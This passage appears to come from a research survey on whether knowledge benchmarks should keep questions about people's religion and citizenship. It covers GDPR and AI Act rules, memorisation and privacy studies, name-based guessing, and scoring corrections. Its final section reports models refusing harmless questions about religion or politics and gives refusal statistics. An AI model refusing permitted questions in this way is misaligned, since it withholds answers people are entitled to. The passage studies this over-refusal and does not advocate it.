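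*Datasheets for Datasets*, the best-known form for documenting datasets, has no question about what builders removed for being sensitive. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed it as a list of questions for builders to answer when they release data. One question is whether the dataset contains anything that people might consider sensitive, with religious beliefs given as an example. A builder who keeps P140 has to answer yes and describe the data, while one who has removed it can truthfully answer no. Another question covers cleaning, including the removal of items, but not whether sensitivity was the reason or how the removal affects later results. The form therefore requires more explanation from builders who keep a sensitive topic than from those who drop it. Adding one question would correct this: did you remove anything because you considered it sensitive and, if so, what, how much and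 by what rule?

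## Protecting people as a reason

None of the six works compared above gives an ethical reason for its choice of relations, but builders could have one. A builder who wanted to remove religion to protect people might argue as follows:

1. The dataset records a protected trait of a named person.
2. Recording that trait, or asking a model about it, can expose or offend the person.
3. The test can do without the question.
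4. The builder should therefore leave it out.

The argument is strongest for a living person who has never discussed their faith in public. Suppose a Wikidata editor has recorded that a little-known chemist belongs to a persecuted minority, and a random draw puts that statement in a benchmark, where it adds little as one question among thousands. If the chemist later gets Wikidata to delete the statement, it will remain in the benchmark and in every copy that other teams have downloaded.

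### Objections to the premises

The first premise is false for many triples, including those about mosques, dead people or bishops. It is also false for most triples about citizenship, which isn't on the GDPR's list. The premise therefore supports removing some triples about religion, such as the one about the chemist, but not the whole relation.

The second premise combines exposure and offence. A benchmark drawn from Wikidata exposes little that a search wouldn't, though copies can remain after the information is deleted. If a deployed model's output wrongly identifies a job applicant to an employer as a member of a banned sect, it could do far more damage than a test question, and developers need tests to find such errors. These arguments are weaker for benchmarks that contain false claims, such as MisBench. When a MisBench question is about a living person's religion, the accompanying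 false passages are fabricated evidence about that person, which anyone can copy from the dataset.

Concerns about offence are harder to answer by comparing harms. Someone may object to a stranger using their faith in an experiment, even if nobody learns anything from it. But that objection applies equally to questions about a person's spouse or place of detention, which builders have kept. A builder who takes it seriously should consider whether to use living people at all, not only whether to ask about their religion.

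Whether the third premise holds depends on the purpose of the test. KAMEL's overall score would barely change without the religion relation. But a reader who wants to know how a model handles people's religions can't infer that from the other relations. OPT-13b, for example, did much better on citizenship than on religion, although both relations are about people and their facts come from the same source.

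The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that leaving the question out protects the person. The omission keeps the chemist's faith out of one more public file, but it doesn't change what a model outputs when someone types in the chemist's name.

### What Article 9 forbids and allows

*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR's official text, bans processing data that reveal a living person's religion or another listed trait. "Processing" includes collecting, storing and publishing, so building a benchmark with such data counts. The ban has ten exceptions, four of which could matter to a benchmark builder.

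The first is explicit consent for a stated purpose. A benchmark builder can't realistically get this from thousands of strangers with Wikidata entries, but could get it from volunteers.

Another exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". It applies to an actor who discusses their Judaism in interviews, but not to the chemist, because a Wikidata editor published the information. A builder who relies on this exception therefore has to check where each fact came from, not just whether it is already online.

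The third exception, for scientific research, requires safeguards for the people concerned and a basis in EU or national law, so a university in one member state may be able to rely on it when a university in another can't. The fourth, for substantial public interest, also needs a basis in law, which the EU's AI Act now provides for a particular kind of test.

Under the GDPR, a living person's citizenship is personal data, so a benchmark builder needs a lawful reason to use it, but usually only the regulation's ordinary rules apply.

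### The AI Act's rule on detecting bias

Checking whether a system treats Muslims worse than Christians usually requires knowing who is Muslim. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) describes this as a clash between non-discrimination law and data protection law. The EU responded with Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. The article allowed providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to process special category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

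The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted Article 10(5) of the AI Act and moved its content to a new Article 4a. The European Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025, and the Parliament and the member states agreed on a text on 7 May 2026. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, as Fazlioglu records in *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

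The new Article 4a keeps the permission for providers of high-risk systems and extends it to the companies and public bodies that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. According to the regulation's preamble, bias can also arise outside high-risk systems, for example in tools that assess applications for permits or licences. The article doesn't oblige the newly included groups to look for bias.

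Strict necessity was in doubt during the negotiations. In January 2026, according to the National Law Review, the EU's two data protection bodies, the EDPB and the EDPS, asked lawmakers to keep the processing strictly necessary. The May agreement restored that standard, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes. Anyone relying on Article 4a must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
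- Technical limits restrict reuse, and strong security measures, including pseudonymisation, protect the data.
- Only authorised people have access, under documented controls and a duty of confidentiality.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not have worked.

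A public benchmark of facts about named people can't meet these conditions. Pseudonymisation replaces names with codes, and a model can't recall the religion of someone identified only by a code. The ban on access by others rules out publishing the questions. The law also requires deletion, but researchers keep benchmarks for years to compare new models with old ones. Article 4a is better suited to an internal check, such as a bank testing whether its credit model disadvantages a religious minority.

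The article also covers only the detection and correction of bias. Comparing a model's error rates for Muslims and Christians might qualify, but measuring how many religions it knows doesn't. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended act, shows that the AI Act still excludes systems and models developed solely for scientific research. Their makers, who may include academic researchers, therefore can't use the article's permission, but they still have to follow the GDPR.

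A separate bill, also called the Digital Omnibus, would change the GDPR itself. The Commission's version would loosen Article 9 for the development and operation of AI, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*. It would also confirm that developers can rely on their "legitimate interests" to train, test and validate models with personal data. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported on 22 October 2026 that the member states had agreed on a position and would next negotiate with the Parliament. The privacy campaign group noyb objected in *AI* (2026) that the member states' text creates "massive loopholes for AI". The bill is not yet law, so Article 9 still applies to benchmark builders.

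### Privacy research needs the same questions

The GDPR also gives people a right to have their personal data erased. A search engine can comply by removing a link from its results, but a language model has no separate entry for each person. Researchers have developed ways to make a model "unlearn" facts, but these methods need a list of what to remove. In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) set out to produce such lists by asking models about people.

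The resulting dataset, WikiMem, covers 243 Wikidata relations, such as spouse, blood type, religion and "convicted of", each recorded for at least 100 people. Each relation has its own sentence templates, 5,650 in all, with one slot for the person and another for the "protected value".

To test whether a model associates Natalie Portman with Israel, Staufer's method measures how surprising the model finds a sentence such as "Natalie Portman's country of citizenship is Israel". It then repeats the measurement with scrambled versions of her name, such as "Natalei Portnam". In simplified form, the score for a person h and a value v is:

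s(h, v) = average NLL(similar names, v) − NLL(h, v)

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the sum of logarithms that BEAR uses for scoring, with the sign reversed, so more surprising sentences have a higher NLL. A high score from Staufer's formula means that the real name makes "Israel" much more likely than a lookalike name does, so the method partly corrects for guesses based on how a name looks. The full formula also compares the name with "this person", but that term cancels at the setting used in the study. The model counts as having memorised the fact if the true value scores higher than 100 wrong ones.

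Staufer tested 15 models on 200 people, half well known and half lesser known. With Llama 3.1 8B, the right value came first in 38.8% of wordings for the well-known people and 22.4% for the others. If one successful wording is enough, the figure for well-known people rises above 80% for every relation tested. Staufer suggests that this looser count may be closer to the legal test, which depends on whether someone could reasonably retrieve the data.

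These results cover only the five most common relations: occupation, language, birthplace, sex or gender, and citizenship. They don't show how often the models had memorised a person's religion, even though WikiMem has templates for it.

### What models associate with ordinary names

A follow-up study, *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026), did include religion. Staufer and Morehouse chose 50 of the 243 relations and adapted the method for commercial models that don't provide sentence probabilities. They gave each model sentences that ended after the first two letters of the last word and asked it to complete the word. Some fragments came from the true answer and 20 were random. Getting the same answer across different fragments indicates a stable association with the name.

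A first test on eight models compared 100 famous people with 100 invented names. Most models gave more consistent answers for the famous people. The larger commercial models often reproduced public figures' religion, party membership and sexual orientation with a precision above 0.8.

Then 303 residents of the EU entered their own names and chose three traits each for GPT-4o to guess. Its top answer was right in 45% of cases. The results varied widely by trait:

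| Trait | Participants who chose it | Top answer correct | Felt like a privacy violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% | 3% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% | 10% |
| Country of citizenship | 28 | 62% | 3% |
| Religion or worldview | 32 | 42% | 0% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% | 2% |

The figures for religion and citizenship come from about thirty people each, and they don't show that GPT-4o had learned anything about those individuals. Poles and Portuguese were overrepresented in the sample, and "Catholic" would be a good guess for many of them. Some of the fragments in the test were also the first two letters of the right answer, which gave the model a small hint. Overall, GPT-4o was right 50% of the time for people who thought their name revealed their background and 28% for those who thought it didn't.

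The participants' reactions bear on the second premise of the privacy argument. They considered only 4% of the answers a privacy violation and were unsure about another 9%. Yet 72% of the participants said they would want models to erase or correct their personal data. Many of those who explained why wrote about ownership and control, and some worried about errors. People may therefore object more to having no say over an answer than to the answer itself.

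This is limited evidence about benchmarks, because the participants had volunteered, picked their own traits and seen the results in private. The chemist in the earlier example would have done none of these things. In a separate survey of 155 EU residents, Staufer and Morehouse found that respondents were most concerned about phone numbers, home addresses and medical conditions. On average, respondents rated the sensitivity of demographic information at 3.8 out of 10, compared with 9.4 for financial information. The average may hide a minority who would be in danger if their religion were disclosed.

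Both studies ask models the kinds of questions that a privacy-minded builder would delete. To find out whether a model links a name to a religion, an auditor has to ask about religion, and ask again after any attempt to erase the link. WikiMem contains real examples of people and values for every relation because its method needs plausible wrong answers. Staufer argues that WikiMem adds no personal data beyond what Wikidata already holds, and a builder who kept P140 would make the same argument.

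False answers are also a concern. Staufer and Morehouse found that some models gave a default answer, such as "bisexual" for sexual orientation, when they had no better one. The researchers recommend treating any consistent answer about an identifiable person as personal data, whether or not it is true. A developer who followed that advice would need to test for false answers about religion too.

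### The ImageNet precedent

Dataset builders have removed sensitive categories on a large scale before. ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs that researchers have used to train and test image recognition since 2009. Its labels came from WordNet, a database of English words, and included slurs and neutral words for kinds of people. In September 2019, the ImageNet team announced that it would remove many of these labels for people. At the time, an art project by Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen was showing visitors which of them a model gave to their faces.

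In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2020) reported that twelve graduate students reviewed the 2,832 categories of people and marked 1,593 (56%) as unsafe. Some were offensive in themselves. Others, including labels for religion and sexual orientation, were "sensitive", meaning that they could offend if applied wrongly. Removing the unsafe categories took out 600,040 images and left 577,244 in the remaining 1,239 categories. The team also had people rate how easily they could picture each remaining category, and only 158 passed.

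This is an imperfect precedent for removing P140, because labelling a photograph differs from asking a model for a fact. ImageNet's annotators looked at pictures of strangers and decided whether a label fitted. A photograph seldom shows what someone believes, so a religious label often recorded only a guess from clothes or skin colour. A triple such as (Muhammad Ali, religion, Islam) can rest on what Ali said and did, and a reader can check it. ImageNet's religious labels are closer to the "name religion" relation of Hernandez and colleagues, which also attaches a faith to a person based on a surface feature, in that case a name.

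Removing a label from ImageNet also prevents image classifiers later trained on it from applying that label to anyone, because they choose from the labels in their training data. Removing P140 from an evaluation dataset doesn't limit a model's output in this way.

ImageNet's builders also gave up less, because the removal didn't change the categories in the part of the collection that most researchers used to compare models. Only three of those 1,000 categories are kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

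### Milder ways to protect people

A builder who accepts the privacy argument for the chemist can often protect the chemist without giving up the topic.

A benchmark that includes only dead people avoids the GDPR, which doesn't apply to them, as the Irish Data Protection Commission confirms in *Does the GDPR apply to deceased persons?* National law may still apply. *Dead Ringers?*, a study of European data protection law, found that countries with almost half the population of the European Economic Area give the dead some direct protection. Estonia protects the data of adults for ten years after death and those of minors for twenty, according to the University of Tartu. A builder could therefore include only people who died more than twenty years ago, which would exclude Ali, who died in 2016. But a dead person's religion may also suggest what religion living relatives have. And such a test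 would measure historical knowledge, so it wouldn't show whether a model is more careful about the living.

Restricting the questions to public figures protects private people, but it rests on the assumption that every fact about a famous person is public. It also makes models' knowledge of most people look better than it is. In Staufer's test, Llama 3.1 8B did much better on well-known people than on the others.

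Self-declared affiliation is a better criterion than fame. A builder would keep a triple only if a source shows the person stating their own faith, which matches both the GDPR's exception for information people have made public and Wikipedia's rule for living people. Ali would stay in and the chemist would drop out. Checking sources takes work, and the remaining subjects would include many clergy and activists, so readers could learn little from the scores about people who keep their faith to themselves. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a test of factual recall.

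A benchmark can protect privacy by using invented people. Builders can use them to test whether a model stereotypes or refuses, as WarBias does with its fictional tenants, but not to test recall, because there are no facts about them to remember. Builders also need to check that an invented name doesn't belong to a real person. Staufer and Morehouse filtered theirs to avoid such overlaps.

Country-level facts, such as a state's official religion, carry even less risk and do have checkable answers. A benchmark can use them to cover religion, but they can't replace questions about people, because a model could know all of them and still give wrong or harmful answers about individuals.

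With restricted access, the builder keeps the original questions but limits who can see them, for example by releasing only the scores for each relation or by sharing the data with researchers who sign an agreement. This prevents uncontrolled copying but makes the results harder for others to check. Storing the data still counts as processing, so the builder needs an exception under Article 9. Testing a commercial model also means sending the names to its provider, a limitation Staufer and Morehouse acknowledge in their own tool.

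Their study suggests another option, letting people test a model on themselves. Participants consented, chose the traits and could judge the answers without a public record of their religion. The server received their names and the first letters of the true values, and the researchers kept neither. This method can reach people who aren't in Wikidata, including those with the most reason to worry about exposure. Its weakness is small samples. When 303 people could choose freely among 50 traits, only 32 chose religion, far too few to compare faiths.

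## Guessed answers and unclear truths as a reason

The Bau Lab, which studies the inner workings of language models, has published a file of facts that GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, completes correctly. One prompt is "Giuseppe Angeli, who has a citizenship of". The model continues with "Italy, was arrested in the US in May", and this is listed in the file as a known fact. But the name looks Italian, so the model could have given the right answer without learning anything about anyone named Giuseppe Angeli.

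A knowledge test's score overstates what a model knows if the model can earn points without recalling facts, and understates it if the test marks true answers as wrong. Questions about religion and citizenship are prone to both errors, so a builder might drop them just to keep the score easy to interpret, as Kalo and Fichtel dropped mass and length from KAMEL. This argument depends on how often a model can guess the answer from a person's name, how much one answer dominates, how many people have several true answers, and how often the truth changes or is disputed, rather than on any view about privacy or offence.

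### Names that give the answer away

Nina Poerner and colleagues proposed a filter for such names in *E-BERT* (2020), and later benchmark builders have copied it. The researcher gives the model a prompt that leaves out the fact in question, such as "Giuseppe Angeli is a common name in the following country:". If the model still answers "Italy", the name alone may explain its answer to the original question.

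*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of this filter to the 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. It flagged a fact if the right answer was among the model's ten most likely replies to the prompt about the name. The filter works only for facts about people's places, countries and languages. There were roughly 200 of these, and it flagged 175, including the one about Angeli. A flag means that the correct answer is poor evidence of recall, but it doesn't prove that the model guessed, since the model may have stored a person's citizenship and also associate the name with that country.

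To study guesses directly, Saynova and colleagues built datasets called PRISM, which include invented people. They generated 1,000 fantasy names and 200 each that sounded German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese, and removed any that exactly matched a Wikidata entry. A model can't recall the citizenship of an invented person, so any consistent answer must have another source. They counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the same question. GPT-2 XL confidently answered that Hirashima Hideyoshi was a citizen of Japan and Serok Nuvrome a citizen of Ukraine.

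The filters missed many such guesses. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,771 cases in which GPT-2 XL answered confidently about an invented subject and no filter flagged the answer. Of these, 790 came from the birthplace and citizenship relations, and most of the rest involved invented cities that the model placed in a country. In one case the model linked "Adolphe Trudeau" to Quebec, perhaps because of the Canadian political family. Models can therefore still get credit for guesses on a benchmark that has been through a name filter.

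The difference between recall and guessing also shows up inside the models. Saynova and colleagues used causal tracing, which involves corrupting the subject's name in the prompt, restoring the model's internal states one at a time, and measuring which of them bring the answer back. For recalled facts, the states that mattered most were in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. For guesses about invented subjects, no position stood out. When the researchers mixed recalled facts with shortcuts and unconfident guesses, the average looked like recall, although recalled facts made up only a third of the mixture. Anyone who treats every correct answer as recall may therefore draw a conclusion that doesn't hold for most of the data.

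GPT-2 XL and the two Llama 2 models in this study are old and small. Current models can recall facts about many more people, so guesses probably account for a smaller share of their correct answers, at least for well-known people. They are still prone to guess about obscure people.

This evidence is about citizenship and birthplace. The name filter doesn't cover religion, because its prompts are meant to be completed with a city or a country. To check religion, a benchmark builder would have to write a new prompt, such as "Muhammad Ali is a common name among followers of".

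### One dominant answer

For religion, there is better evidence of another problem, repeated answers. The first five religion items in the Bau Lab file concern a caliph, a Mughal emperor, the historian Ibn Khaldun, the Deobandi movement and the Northern Nigeria Protectorate, and the answer to all five is Islam. GPT-2 XL continued the prompt about the emperor, Farrukhsiyar, with "Islam, but he is not a Muslim". The item still counts as known because the expected word appears.

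The wording of a question alone can produce the dominant answer. Saynova and colleagues blurred the subject's name and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. For 22 of the 1,209 facts it rose instead, meaning the name of the person or group had made the model less likely to give the right answer. Some of these facts used the wording "is affiliated with the religion of", after which the model always answered Islam.

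A model can exploit a dominant answer even if it knows nothing about the subjects. Suppose that 60% of the people in a religion relation share one religion. A program that always names that religion scores 60%, so a model's score of 70% is less impressive than it looks. A simple correction shows how much of the distance between the constant answer and a perfect score the model has covered:

corrected score = (s − b) / (1 − b)

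Here s is the model's score and b is the score from always giving the most common answer. With s = 0.70 and b = 0.60, the result is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, so the model closes only a quarter of the gap between b and a perfect score. A model that scores lower than b gets a negative result.

The correction can lower a score considerably. BERT-large scored 32.3% on LAMA, but giving the most frequent answers scored 22.0%, so the model's corrected score is about 0.13. LAMA's relation for continents is an extreme case. Wiland and colleagues found that the correct answer was Antarctica for 72% of its subjects, because a random draw from Wikidata includes many small islands near the Antarctic coast. A model that scored 72% on that relation would have a corrected score of zero. Similarly, OPT-13b's 31% on religion in KAMEL is hard to interpret without knowing how often the most common religion was the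 correct answer.

The baseline b can also be the accuracy of a better guesser, such as a program that sees only the names. If that program could reach 68% in the example above, the model's 70% would give (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06. This corrects for names that hint at the answer as well as for the dominant answer, but the builder has to make the name-only program first.

The corrected score does not measure the share of people whose religion the model has learned. Suppose 60 of 100 people belong to the majority faith. One model names that faith for all 60 and gets 10 of the other 40 right. Another has learned the religion of 42 people in the majority and 28 outside it, and gets the rest wrong. Both have 70% accuracy and a corrected score of 0.25, although the second may have learned many more people's religions. Accuracy for each group would distinguish them, because the first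 model gets 100% for the majority and 25% for everyone else, while the second gets 70% for both.

A benchmark builder can also keep any answer from dominating by using each one equally often, as BEAR does, but this drops some smaller faiths.

### Several true answers

A benchmark score may be too low when a question has several true answers. Wiland and colleagues manually checked 100 random facts from LAMA and 100 from the larger version of BEAR. Almost all the facts were correct, but 35% of those from LAMA had more than one correct answer among the words the model could choose from. The figure was 11% for BEAR, which uses closed lists of answers.

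A question about someone's citizenship has more than one correct answer if the person holds two passports. Many benchmark builders delete every question for which their database lists more than one answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) did this when testing whether models encode more knowledge than they output. The rule depends on the database being complete. If Wikidata lists only one of Natalie Portman's two citizenships, the question about her stays in, and a model that answers with the other can be marked wrong.

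A person's religion can also have several correct answers, some more specific than others. A Catholic is also a Christian, and a Sunni is also a Muslim. Gekhman and colleagues rejected place of birth because a city, a state and a country can all be correct, and they would probably have to reject religion for a similar reason. Citizenship is easier in this respect because the answer is always a country.

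Accepting several answers, as KAMEL does, would solve much of this. A builder who wants to keep the topic could also specify the level of detail in the question, for example by asking which branch of Christianity someone belongs to.

### Answers that change or that people dispute

Wiland and colleagues dropped the relation for a person's place of residence because people move. A model trained on data from the same period as the test would have an unfair advantage over an older or newer one. Citizenship and religion also change, though less often than addresses, as people naturalise, convert or leave their faith and as states dissolve.

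The opening example may have this fault too. The file doesn't specify which Giuseppe Angeli is the subject. One man of that name was a Venetian painter who died in 1798, decades before Italy became a single state. If he is the subject, "Italy" describes where he came from but can't be his citizenship. A model that answered "the Republic of Venice" would be marked wrong for a more accurate answer.

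Adding a date to a question usually keeps its answer from changing. "What was Muhammad Ali's religion in 1980?" has a stable answer, and so does a question about the citizenship of someone who died long ago in a state that still exists. The answer also has to be something a model could have learned, and few sources record the exact year a lesser-known person converted.

When people dispute who belongs to a religion or which state an area is part of, the builder can name the authority in the question, since a date doesn't settle the dispute. For example, the question can ask which religion a person says they follow. Deleting an individual question makes sense when no such wording works.

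### How builders' rules treat the two relations

Several builders have turned these concerns into rules for choosing relations. For BEAR, two of the researchers independently reviewed KAMEL's 234 relations, discussed their disagreements, and removed two-thirds. Wiland and colleagues list four common reasons for removal: too few answers with enough subjects to build a balanced list, facts likely to change, incomplete answers in Wikidata, and subjects or answers so varied that no template fits them all. They removed "country" for the last reason, since it connects events, ships and websites to a country. Their examples of removed relations don't include religion or citizenship. They kept birthplace, place of death and the country an athlete represents, so they had no general objection to facts that link people to countries.

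Gekhman and colleagues started with 24 relations and kept those that met two rules. A relation had to be "hard to guess", with many possible answers and no common answer that would often be right, and "well-defined", with a single specific answer. Only spouse, child, author, manufacturer and record label passed, and they used all but child, which overlaps with spouse. Neither citizenship nor religion was among the 24, so they never applied the rules to either. But the two relations about a thing's country failed because they were too easy to guess, and citizenship would almost certainly fail for the same reason.

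In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) used similar rules and explicitly excluded citizenship because a model can often infer the answer from surface patterns without having memorised it. They kept father, mother, spouse and date of birth, and don't mention religion. For PRISM, Saynova and colleagues kept citizenship and six other relations from LAMA. They left out relations in which a few answers dominate, which may be why religion is missing, though they don't say so.

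The table applies the main rules to both relations. The builders reported only one of the verdicts, the exclusion of citizenship as guessable. The others are inferences from the rules.

| Rule | Source | Citizenship | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many possible answers, none much more common than the rest | Gekhman and colleagues | Fails, with about 200 countries | Fails, with even fewer major faiths |
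| One specific answer | Gekhman and colleagues | Passes, except for people with several citizenships | Fails, because "Christian" and "Catholic" can both be true |
| No guessing from surface patterns | Cheang and colleagues | Fails | Fails for many names |
| No significant change over time | Wiland and colleagues | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Similar kinds of subjects | Wiland and colleagues | Passes | Fails unless the builder removes mosques, books and movements |

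None of these rules is based on sensitivity, and they can lead to the opposite of what a privacy-minded builder would choose. Cheang and colleagues removed citizenship, which is harmless to disclose for most public figures, but kept birth dates and mothers' names, which banks have long used to check customers' identities. The identity of a person's spouse is private, hard to guess and liable to change, so whether to include it in a benchmark depends on which of these a builder cares about.

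The rules also suit particular experiments. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question, looking for facts that a model never produced but could still recognise internally, and found them in 9% of the questions. The experiment couldn't have worked with religion, because 1,000 attempts would very likely include every major faith at least once. A benchmark builder who only wants to know how often a model's first answer is right doesn't have this problem and can correct for guessing afterwards, so copying the rule would remove both topics for no good reason.

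### Removing questions instead of relations

All these faults vary from person to person, which is a strong reason not to delete a whole relation. For example, Giuseppe Angeli's name suggests Italy, but Natalie Portman's doesn't suggest Israel.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) removed facts that models could guess. They were testing whether a model can combine two facts without writing down the step in between, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where someone was born. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku only the person's name, asked for the country of birth, and dropped the item if either model guessed correctly. They kept Natalie Portman because neither model guessed that she was born in Israel. They applied the same filter to the locations of universities, which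 removed the University of Washington but kept the International Graduate School of English, which is in South Korea.

They also dealt with dominant answers question by question. Like Kim and colleagues, they asked each model an incomplete version of the question, here with a phrase such as "the person" in place of the name. If the model still gave the right answer, they left the question out of that model's score.

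When GPT-4o knew both facts, it combined them correctly in 84.5% of cases if the link between them was a country, but in only 5.7% if the link was a year. If Yang and colleagues had excluded every country relation as guessable, they would have found almost no sign that models can combine facts.

However, only 28 of the 7,232 questions in the final dataset use a person's country of birth. The name filter isn't the only cause, because the researchers also removed every question whose subject and final answer appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. Even so, a builder who filters strictly needs to start with a large supply of questions.

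The filter also changes the mix of people in the test, because it removes those whose names match their country of birth. Those who remain have names that suggest another country or none, and are more likely to come from families that have moved. If a builder applied the same filter to religion, it would remove the question about Muhammad Ali, who took a Muslim name when he joined the Nation of Islam, though it would probably keep the question if it used his birth name, Cassius Clay. A score on the remaining questions is a better measure of recall, but it no longer measures how the model does on people in general.

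Another remedy is to keep the question but make the wrong answers harder to rule out. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that had learned facts from English text could use them in Persian. Each of their 500 questions has one right answer and four wrong ones, with an easy and a hard version of the wrong answers. They drew the easy ones at random from the other answers in the same relation. They chose the hard ones to be plausible, so an Iranian poet's birthplace would appear among other Iranian cities rather than distant capitals.

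For citizenship, their instructions call for wrong answers that are countries where the person lived or worked, or that people wrongly associate with them. The instructions exclude any country where the person has ever been, or may have been, a citizen, so the United States could never appear as a wrong answer for Portman. This prevents a true second citizenship from being treated as false, which could happen in MisBench and CONFLICTBANK.

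The choice of wrong answers made a large difference. In their main experiment, Oji and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned the test subjects from the Persian training text. The model trained on the rest got 42.4% of the Persian questions right with random wrong answers and 32.4% with plausible ones, where blind guessing would give 20%. On facts about subjects from the Persian-speaking world that it had already answered correctly in English, the model scored 55.2% in Persian with random wrong answers and 25.0% with plausible ones. The second figure rests on only about 24 facts, so its exact size means little, but a drop makes sense because a Persian name is a stronger clue when the other options are foreign than when they are all Iranian.

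This remedy works less well for religion. The religion relation in this dataset has 25 questions but only eight different answers, and Oji and colleagues warn that good results on it may partly reflect this small number. If each question's four wrong options come from the same eight religions, they include more than half of the seven available, which leaves little room to make the options harder. Balancing the answers and reporting accuracy for each religion may work better.

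### Guessing as a behaviour to measure

The measurement argument holds for someone who wants to know how much a model has memorised, because guesses from a name spoil that result. But a deployed model may make the same kind of guess about a job applicant, and a benchmark without guessable questions can't detect it.

Guesses also go wrong for particular kinds of people. Wiland and colleagues describe a question about where Kazım Ayvaz, a Turkish Olympic medallist, died. He died in Sweden, but Llama 2 13B chose Turkey, giving it a probability of 60% and Sweden about 1%. They call such errors educated guesses. The guess would be right for most people born in Turkey but fails for those who emigrated. A similar guess about religion would fail for converts, people who have left their faith and members of minorities whose names resemble those of the majority. These people may have the most to lose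 from a wrong answer.

A builder can measure how much a model guesses from names by splitting the questions into two groups instead of deleting the easy ones. One group would ask about people whose names suggest the right citizenship or religion, and the other about people whose names suggest the wrong one. If a model got 90% of the first group right and 40% of the second, the gap would suggest that it relies heavily on names, provided that the people in both groups were equally well known. The builder can also use invented names, as PRISM does, and check whether the model says that the answer is unknown. A model that refuses for some other reason would also pass this check, so the builder would need to look at its answers about real people too.

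Researchers might hope to identify guesses from a model's internal states without asking such questions. Saynova and colleagues had some success with a small classifier, which sorted examples into recalled facts, shortcuts, unconfident guesses and ordinary text with 72% to 78% accuracy, where chance would give 25%. But their shortcut examples involved invented subjects, about whom the model had nothing to recall.

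The method is much less reliable for people covered in the model's training data. Cheang and colleagues tested methods for detecting false answers that come from a strong association with the subject, such as naming Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the methods scored between 0.48 and 0.69 on these answers for one Llama 3 model, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on false answers without such an association. The experiment covered parents, spouses and birth dates, so it doesn't show how well detection would work for citizenship or religion. If the result carries over, researchers could use internal states to detect many guesses about unfamiliar people, but few false answers based on associations with a well-known person. To find those, they would still have to ask the model the question and know the right answer.

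## Refusals as a reason

Safety training can make a model refuse even harmless questions about religion, ethnicity or politics. If a benchmark marks every refusal as an error, its score combines refusals with gaps in knowledge. A builder might therefore drop the topics that models often refuse, so that the score measures only knowledge. That makes the score easier to interpret, but readers can no longer tell whether a model answers questions about religion at all.

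Some researchers already exclude questions because models refuse to answer them. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models' values with those of respondents to a European survey, and its main analysis leaves out any question that at least one model refused completely, even if the other models answered it. One of the excluded questions asks where the respondent stands between left and right, and another asks how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work. The survey's respondents also declined these two questions more often than any others (14.9% and 13.2%).

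### Two models and 100 questions

Suppose a benchmark asks 100 questions about the religion of well-known people. Model A answers 60 of them and gets 54 right. Model B answers 95 and gets 70 right. Three figures describe each result:

refusal rate = refused / asked

accuracy when answered = right / answered

overall accuracy = right / asked = (1 − refusal rate) × accuracy when answered

| | Model A | Model B |
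|---|---|---|
| Right | 54 | 70 |
| Wrong | 6 | 25 |
| Refused | 40 | 5 |
| Refusal rate | 40% | 5% |
| Overall accuracy | 54% | 70% |
| Accuracy when answered | 90% | about 74% |

B has higher overall accuracy, but A is more accurate on the questions it answers. B is the better choice for someone who wants as many correct answers as possible. A made 6 false claims about people's faith and B made 25, so A is the better choice for someone who worries about such claims.

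Suppose that these questions belong to a benchmark of 1,000, and that both models get 720 of the other 900 right. With refusals counted as errors, A scores 77.4% and B 79.0%. If the builder drops religion, both score 80%. Reporting the refusal rate beside both accuracies for each topic would separate refusals from wrong answers, so the builder doesn't need to drop any topic.

Accuracy when answered can mislead if reported alone, because the model's refusals determine which questions count. If A refused to answer about the 40 people it knew least about, its 90% overstates its knowledge. If A had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 54% to 94%, while B could only have scored between 70% and 75%. A would need to be right about 16 of those 40 people to match B's 70 correct answers.

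*KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and things, contains a real pair of this kind. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.80% of the subjects correctly. But Llama described 30.00% falsely and Gemma 58.67%, because Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma only about 3%. When they did answer, Llama was right about 56% of the time and Gemma about 40%.

### Unwilling or unable

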